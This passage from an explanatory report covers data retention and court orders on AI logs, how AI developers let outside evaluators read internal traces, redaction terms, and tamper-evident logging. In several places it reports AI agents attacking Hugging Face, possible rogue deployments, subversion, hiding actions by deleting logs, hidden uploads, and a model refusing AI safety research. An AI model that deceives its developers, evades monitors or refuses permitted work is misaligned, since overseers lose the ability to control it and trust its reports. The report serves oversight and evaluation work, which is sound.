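| The regular API with standard retention | No | Yes |

An insurer could therefore have a valid agreement covering its coding agent while its monitor sends patient data to Claude without coverage. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan and a self-hosted Watcher that calls the API are separate uses, and the insurer would have to configure both. Anthropic's agreement also doesn't cover Claude bought through another company's cloud, so an insurer that buys it that way would need to arrange coverage with the cloud provider.

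The table also shows that health data can be covered without zero data retention. An insurer that insisted on zero data retention would usually have to give up Anthropic's most capable models, but it could use them if it accepted 30 days of storage under the right configuration.

### When a court asks for the records

Promises about how long data is kept usually make an exception for legal requirements. OpenAI had to rely on that exception after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's records for answers that copied their articles.

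In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order affected consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the records it had already set aside.

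The two sides then disputed how many conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20-million sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected users' privacy well enough.

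The sample contained consumer chats rather than agent traces, but a court could make a similar order about traces. If the software supplier sued an American insurer, claiming that the insurer's agent had copied its code, the supplier could ask for every session in which the agent had opened that code. Some of those sessions would also contain patients' records. Zero data retention would leave the model provider with little to hand over, but the insurer's self-hosted monitor might still hold every session.

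A short retention limit reduces what a court can reach, but only if the insurer sets it before a dispute. Once the insurer expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant traces, and a judge may penalise it if the monitor keeps deleting them automatically. If a vendor hosts the traces, the insurer should require the vendor to report any legal demand before answering it, where the law allows. A German insurer would also want that warning because, under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order doesn't by itself make it lawful to send patients' data abroad, and the insurer would need time to find a legal basis or contest the demand.

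## How do AI developers let outside evaluators read their internal records?

An AI developer has different secrets to protect than the insurer does. Its internal records include traces from unreleased models, collected during training, testing and use by its own staff. These records also show how it trains its models, which competitors would like to know.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators read the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. OpenAI says outside assessors also protect a developer against merely confirming what it already believes.

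METR took part in most of the arrangements developers tried in 2026. The other evaluators included Redwood Research and Transluce, which both study AI safety, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research, which makes Watcher, also evaluates models for developers.

Some of the agreements between developers and evaluators use terms from training. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A rollout is the record of one attempt, so an agent's rollouts are traces.

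| When | Who examined whom | What they could read | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | METR; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Raw chains of thought from internal models; non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI | One-month assessment window |
| Summer | Two people from METR and one from Redwood; OpenAI | Records of the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site, over three visits |
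| 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood; OpenAI | Internal code and documentation | Under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises |
| From October | Six people from METR; Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, with some exclusions | Company laptops and office space |
| Agreed in November | Apollo Research; OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months |
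| Agreed in November | METR; OpenAI | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | One training run |
| Agreed in November | Transluce; OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, their results and related safety documents | Six weeks |
| Agreed in November | Goodfire; OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

### Written answers or the records themselves

A developer exposes the least when it shows an evaluator a document and answers questions about it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws partly on five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of a risk report. METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator can find gaps and contradictions this way, but will probably miss a problem that nobody at the company has written about.

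METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, so METR could test what the models could do. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

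METR says this gave it more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had. Its evidence from its own tests deserves more trust than its evidence about what agents did in the companies' daily work. METR ran the tests itself and could read the models' reasoning behind each result, but it relied largely on the companies' own accounts of the daily work. This kept most internal traces private but left METR unable to check everything it was told.

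After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outsiders needed access to OpenAI's internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave three outside investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice. They used the extra time to look at more data and run more experiments. Evaluators often can't tell which records they need until they have read some, so a list of files agreed in advance is likely to leave something out.

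### Whose laptop, and whose office

In a three-week pilot, OpenAI let METR and Redwood test the system that monitors its internal agents, but tightly controlled their working conditions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". According to METR, one of its researchers had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year.

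If the records never leave the developer's building, a later breach at the evaluator can't expose them, and the evaluator has much less opportunity to copy them. But the work is slow, because the evaluator can't easily bring its own software or return to the records when new questions come up. Using the developer's device may also let the developer see what the evaluator searches for. If the evaluator started reading everything about one failed safety test, the developer could learn the focus of the investigation before being asked any questions.

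Anthropic gives METR's evaluators more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee can therefore mention something the evaluators didn't know to ask about.

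METR is the only evaluator with this much access at Anthropic, which is developing three levels:

- At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle level, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
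- At the highest level, an evaluator has access like an employee's and can publish on similar terms.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic may give SecureBio more access after the current review. Starting with limited access lets Anthropic find out whether an evaluator can keep information confidential. It also means most evaluators will see only the records Anthropic considers relevant to their question.

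UA.News reports that Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Like those inspectors, METR has daily access to staff and systems. But Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The individual agreements are narrower than this list. The AI blog thezvi quotes much of the detail.

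Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

In the first stage, Apollo will see selected models and checkpoints, the relevant training data and test results, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It will also see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will have the computing power to run its own experiments.

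The claims need different evidence. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo could look at how OpenAI scored the model's attempts in the relevant training run. To confirm that models never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need a nearly complete record of that use. If it could read only the sessions that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it couldn't rule out attempts that the monitors missed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and any such gap would weaken the third claim most.

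METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It may sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run and will set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

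Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and could learn how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help the company monitor and debug its training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is closer to specialist help than to outside inspection.

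### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

In October, METR proposed a broader investigation called an alignment assessment. It would survey the ways a developer's agents misbehave and consider the worst outcomes that could plausibly follow. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

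A trace often has more than one explanation, and evaluators need the model and a copy of the environment it worked in to test them. Suppose a trace shows that an unreleased agent deleted a log. The agent might have been hiding its actions, or it might have been freeing space on a full disk. An evaluator could rerun the task a hundred times with plenty of disk space and count how often the agent still deleted the log.

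CNA reports that on 14 October METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about any limits on access. In a private interview, staff could say, for example, that engineers had stopped using one of the company's monitors because it was too slow, which is unlikely to appear in the monitor's documentation.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its November agreement covers less than METR proposed. Examining one training run in depth may reveal more about that run than a broad survey would. But a model can also learn unwanted behavior in another run, or behave differently once employees give it real work.

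### Why models do most of the reading

Evaluators can't read all the traces from a large training run themselves. If a run produced a trillion tokens of traces, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years to read them. (A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.) If the developer let the evaluator use models that together read 400 million tokens a minute, the models would finish in about 42 hours.

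A trillion tokens of plain text takes up roughly four terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. An evaluator could carry that away, which is one reason for a developer to have evaluators work on its own devices. Few evaluators could process that much text quickly on their own machines, so in practice the grading models would have to run on the developer's systems. The evaluator would work with the models' results and open individual traces to check them.

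The developer may insist that the evaluator use the developer's own models to read the traces, as OpenAI did when METR monitored GPT-5's raw reasoning. The evaluator then depends on the developer for its tools as well as its evidence, and the models could share the blind spots that the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator could partly check for this by planting known misbehaviour in a sample of traces.

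In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to their report. They considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, left out key details, or were very hard to understand. The investigators were on site for six days, so they had little time to check the results.

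Even an accurate model leaves people with many sessions to check. If each session contained 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would be ten million sessions. A model that flagged one in a thousand would leave 10,000 to check. At ten minutes each, six people working full time would need about seven weeks, longer than Transluce's whole engagement.

An evaluator could read a random sample of sessions instead, but that works only for common problems. If one session in a million contained serious misbehaviour, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. The evaluator would probably need to use models to search every session and people to read the flagged sessions and some of the others.

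Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a related criticism from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. He argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they receive and will inevitably leave some unread. Grading models can ease that problem, but someone still has to decide what they should look for. Wider access is therefore much more useful if the evaluator has enough people, time and computing power to take advantage of it.

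### Does OpenAI's access match Altman's pledge?

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of such access.

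Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and OpenAI chooses the employees. If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a model might not want the company to know about that conversation.

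Slack messages would also help an evaluator check the official record. A safety document might list a test as complete even though the engineers' messages show that half of it failed and nobody had time to repeat it, and an evaluator who read only the document wouldn't know to ask about the failure.

thezvi adds that none of the four agreements is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work comes fairly close, since it covers internal use and detection. But finding out whether a model could subvert OpenAI's safeguards is different from finding out whether OpenAI applied those safeguards every time it promised to.

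Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Fired employees may not be neutral about the company, but the published terms support their main complaint. An employee who couldn't use Slack and could discuss work only with approved colleagues would find it hard to do the job.

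OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they assess. This access is not like an employee's, though OpenAI's account is a reasonable description of a first attempt at a difficult kind of review.

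### The case for more access and the fear of leaks

Apollo Research argues in general for showing evaluators sensitive training records. If the only good evidence for a developer's safety claim is in records it can't publish, outsiders have to take the claim on trust. An independent evaluator can examine the records and report only the conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without revealing how it trains its models.

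Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, requires skills that aren't needed to build a product. An evaluator that works with several developers could build those skills and use them at each company. Apollo earns money from such work, so it benefits if developers accept the argument.

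METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows what access can add. Some METR staff spent months on what one colleague called a "deep-access investigation". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with wide uncertainty. thezvi notes that the public models alone still left room to argue that progress had been fairly steady apart from one jump, but that data from Anthropic's unreleased models made this hard to maintain.

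Experience with several developers makes an evaluator more useful, but CNA reports that developers fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. For example, a METR researcher might examine Anthropic's training one month and OpenAI's the next. Even an honest researcher would remember that a certain method worked at Anthropic, and might reveal it by asking a question at OpenAI.

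Developers' trade secrets are also hard to separate from the evidence evaluators need. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new method of scoring a model's attempts during training could be a trade secret and also the reason the model learned to deceive its users.

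This is a good argument for withholding particular secrets, but a weaker one for choosing which employees an evaluator may meet, because that also keeps the evaluator from hearing opinions, complaints and news of mistakes that no rival could use. Anthropic's terms are closer to withholding particular secrets, since they exclude a few subjects, including model architecture, and otherwise give METR broad access. But Anthropic chose METR itself and gives no other organisation that access.

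### How evaluators protect what they learn

Evaluators can make developers more willing to share by handling secrets carefully. In February 2026, METR described its six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to projects that most of its own staff can't see. METR puts the level in the name of each document and Slack channel, so people don't have to remember what they may repeat.

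When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can run the model and read its answers. They also keep a secret copy of the evaluation code, because changes to the code could reveal what they were testing.

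METR's rules cover ordinary leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room or a discussion overheard through a thin wall. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR has no access to a model. If they denied having access whenever that was true, their silence about another model would reveal that METR did have access to it. METR lists public prediction markets as a risk too, since someone's forecast about a model could reflect inside knowledge.

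METR runs background and reference checks on new staff, then has them practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. They must be able to support any comment about an AI developer with public information alone. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and encourages staff to report their own. This probably works better than punishing every mistake, because a researcher who mentions a codename in the wrong channel can limit the damage only by telling someone quickly.

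METR's technical security measures are more conventional. Staff need a phishing-resistant login and, for most services, a METR-approved device. METR restricts which programs can run on its computers and encrypts some documents so that only authorised devices can open them. It collects activity logs in one place, looks for signs of stolen accounts, and escalates alerts that are unresolved after 12 hours. Outside specialists advise METR, and it tests or audits its security at least once a year.

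METR had two security incidents after it published this account, so the measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. They matter most when an evaluator keeps a developer's information on its own systems. Evaluators who use the developer's laptops leave mainly with what they remember and any notes the developer allows. Codenames and rules about conversation still help protect that information.

Apollo Research similarly limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical. This makes leaks less likely but hinders the pooling of experience that Apollo describes. A researcher who has seen an unusual failure at one developer might recognise it immediately at another, yet be unable to tell the colleague working there. The evaluator would have to describe the failure without saying whose model it was or how the developer had trained it.

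### Could an evaluator read the insurer's session?

A developer's records could also include the insurer's session. If the insurer's engineers use Claude Code without zero data retention, Anthropic may store the patients' log for a time, and six people from METR now have access to many of Anthropic's systems.

Press accounts differ on whether METR's evaluators can read Anthropic's customer data. CNA's later report says that customer data is off limits to METR. CNA's earlier *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News instead list it among the things that Anthropic can have removed from METR's publications. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says both that staff can't share user data with METR and that Anthropic can redact it. If the data is only redacted, an evaluator will have read a patient's name,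 for example, before it is removed from the report.

Excluding all customer records would protect customers best, but METR then couldn't check how Claude behaves in customers' work. If agents like the insurer's often changed live settings without permission, the evidence would be in the records METR couldn't open. Grouped results, like those METR received in Anthropic's spring pilot, could provide some of the missing information.

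At OpenAI, METR will read rollouts from a training run, and Apollo will look at how models behave during internal use. Neither review should normally involve the insurer's sessions, but customers' text can reach an evaluator indirectly. Training data may include conversations that people allowed the developer to use, and an employee might give an agent a customer's support request to work on. Traces of internal use also contain employees' questions and mistakes, so the developer's engineers have the same interest in limiting access as the insurer's engineers.

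The insurer's data is perhaps most likely to reach an evaluator through an incident report. If the insurer complained to its model provider about the changed setting and attached the trace, the provider might file that trace with other examples of misbehaviour. The insurer should either check beforehand whether outside evaluators may read such files and whether its contract allows it, or send a version with invented patients.

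## How can the public trust an outside review of confidential records?

Only a few people will read the records that evaluators see inside an AI developer. Everyone else has to rely on what the evaluators publish, and the developer usually has some say in that. Similarly, if the monitor vendor announced that the insurer's agents had behaved well all year, the insurer's patients could not open the traces to check.

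### Who can cut what

Publication terms varied widely during 2026, even between reviews by the same evaluator:

| Review | What the company can cut | What the evaluator can say about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Anything, because OpenAI approves the whole text | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on four companies | Any non-public information about itself | METR notes a cut if it considers it highly relevant to its conclusions |
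| OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood | Sensitive information | The evaluators can't independently disclose the cuts |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Narrowly defined passages | METR can publicly question a cut without revealing the contents |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

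METR (2026) states at the top of its summary of the June test that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A reader can't tell from this whether the team changed anything.

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what was important. It adds that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but that it didn't consider those cuts serious enough to mention individually.

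The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, received a bad private assessment and left, the public report could have looked the same.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but its report is probably somewhat more favorable to the companies than one by a reviewer who never needed to work with them again.

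In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood agreed to this but expect more openness in future evaluations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings. Readers therefore know that findings are missing, but they can't tell how important those findings are.

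METR's terms at Anthropic are better because, CNA reports, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. However, Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR therefore can't judge whether that material matters, as an evaluator can when a company redacts a passage the evaluator has already read.

Legal privilege mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers. If a company's lawyers led its internal inquiry into an incident, the most candid account might be privileged. Anthropic says it excludes architecture because of the high risk of leaks. That concern is reasonable, but architecture can also affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down, and therefore how well anyone can monitor the model.

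### Conclusions without their evidence

A redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave the conclusion in place. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to cut confidential information even when it is the evidence behind a finding. Suppose Apollo discovered that some training tasks gave full marks to models that switched off a logging program. If OpenAI considered the tasks and their scoring rules confidential, the published report might say only that some of the training rewarded subversion. Readers wouldn't know how many such tasks Apollo had found. If the report reached a favourable conclusion instead, they couldn't judge whether the hidden evidence supported it.

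Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in May, for example, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's records. If the records didn't settle the question and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the review's conclusions. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence keeps rumours out of the report but gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know.

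Transluce has a stricter limit, since it can't share results about internal-only models with the public. OpenAI's staff may be using those models long before anyone outside hears of them.

An evaluator who has read the full text can check redactions on the public's behalf. Anthropic made five cuts to a public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator asked four questions about them:

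- What kind of material did Anthropic remove?
- Was its stated reason correct?
- Did the cut strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did it affect any of METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better. But it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. It also noticed that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

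Besides those five passages, readers couldn't see other information that Anthropic sent METR privately. METR dropped or softened some criticisms after receiving it. For example, METR had wanted a better explanation of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause. The review marks the objection as resolved without giving the explanation, so readers have to trust METR that it was a good one. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared privately.

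### What the companies asked for in October

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

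Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

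These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can control much of a report without claiming a right to approve the text. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

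The companies and evaluators also discussed having a developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would help protect trade secrets. But engineers would probably speak less freely with a colleague listening, and qualified evaluators are so scarce that barring them from working at two developers at once could leave some developers without one.

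### Who pays, and who chooses?

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Its funding comes mainly from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. AI companies give it free access to their models and free credits for running them. The credits are valuable (about $600,000 worth were stolen). METR could in principle buy them, but it couldn't buy access to a company that didn't want to let it in.

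Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even if nobody says so. METR and Redwood acknowledge some of this pressure in their work on the Hugging Face attack. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and say that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also say that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

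Some evaluators also have commercial ties. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt another part of its parent company. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". When Anthropic announced the partnership with Faculty, it said the terms for access and reporting were still under discussion.

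Apollo Research has a more complicated conflict of interest. It will assess OpenAI's models and monitoring while selling Watcher, whose default grading models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A dispute over a critical report could hurt its work with OpenAI to fit Watcher to Codex. But Codex has its own automatic reviewer, which competes with Watcher, so Apollo might gain customers if it found OpenAI's monitoring weak. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

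Under its published norms, Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This rule works for an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, but not when Apollo itself has the interest, which it has had more reason to have since it started selling its product, Watcher. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, the company announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business that can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose. There is no evidence that Watcher has influenced any of Apollo's findings. Apollo could make its independence easier to judge by describing its relationship with OpenAI in each report on the company and letting an organisation without such ties check the parts about monitoring.

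In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions. Reuters reports that it calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House Accord that AI executives signed later that month includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

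### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, they were accused of, among other things, passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The first reports did not identify the organisation or the information.

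The Wall Street Journal later gave a fuller account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. He had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, which has since hired him. The investigators asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app, and found that some researchers had set their messages to disappear.

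OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

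All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Their accounts of what the company told them differ:

- According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and took out company secrets first.
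- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously. OpenAI has published no evidence for its accusations, but it may have some that outsiders can't see. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company didn't give more specific reasons.

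The dismissals could weaken outside reviews even if OpenAI was right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for conversations with auditors. An engineer who knows which subjects are off limits can speak freely about everything else. Without such rules, engineers are safest saying as little as possible, and an evaluator who relies on interviews may never learn which records to ask for.

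### Detecting changes to the record

Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish can be wrong if someone has altered the records. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It gives each entry a hash that depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i in the log, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

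In a toy version, each entry in the insurer's log has a number. The chain starts from h₀ = 0, and each new hash is the last two digits of 7 times the previous hash plus the entry's number. Someone later edits the second entry to hide the printed password, which changes its number from 47 to 20.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the claims log | 12 | 12 | 12 |
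| The agent runs a script, which prints the password | 47, then 20 | 31 | 04 |
| The agent changes the live setting | 58 | 75 | 86 |

The edit also changes the last hash, although nobody touched the last entry. Anyone could hide an edit in this toy version by choosing a replacement entry that gives the same two digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

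An administrator who controls the whole log could still edit the entry and recalculate every hash after it, so the insurer has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else. If the vendor already holds the hash 75, the insurer can't later present a log that ends in 86. The vendor needs only the hash for this check, so it doesn't have to read any patient's details. But if the insurer sends a hash once an hour, an administrator has up to an hour to change new entries unnoticed.

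A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the diagnostic script had sent the claims log to the supplier and the trace didn't show it, the chain would still be valid. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

Gaps in the records are a practical problem for evaluators. Reuters reports that during the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had numbered each transcript and given its hash to an outsider when the transcript was created, the evaluators could have counted how many were missing, though not how many sessions OpenAI had never recorded.

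### Recording what the agent doesn't report

To catch the script's hidden upload, the insurer would have to record activity outside the agent's own software. AgentSight, an open-source research tool from 2025, does this at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs observe system activity without changes to the agent's code.

AgentSight reads the messages between the agent and its model just before the agent's machine encrypts them or just after it decrypts them. It also records what the operating system does, such as starting programs, opening files and making network connections. It then matches the messages to these actions by process and time, and a language model can look for actions that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Its developers report that it slows agents by less than 3%.

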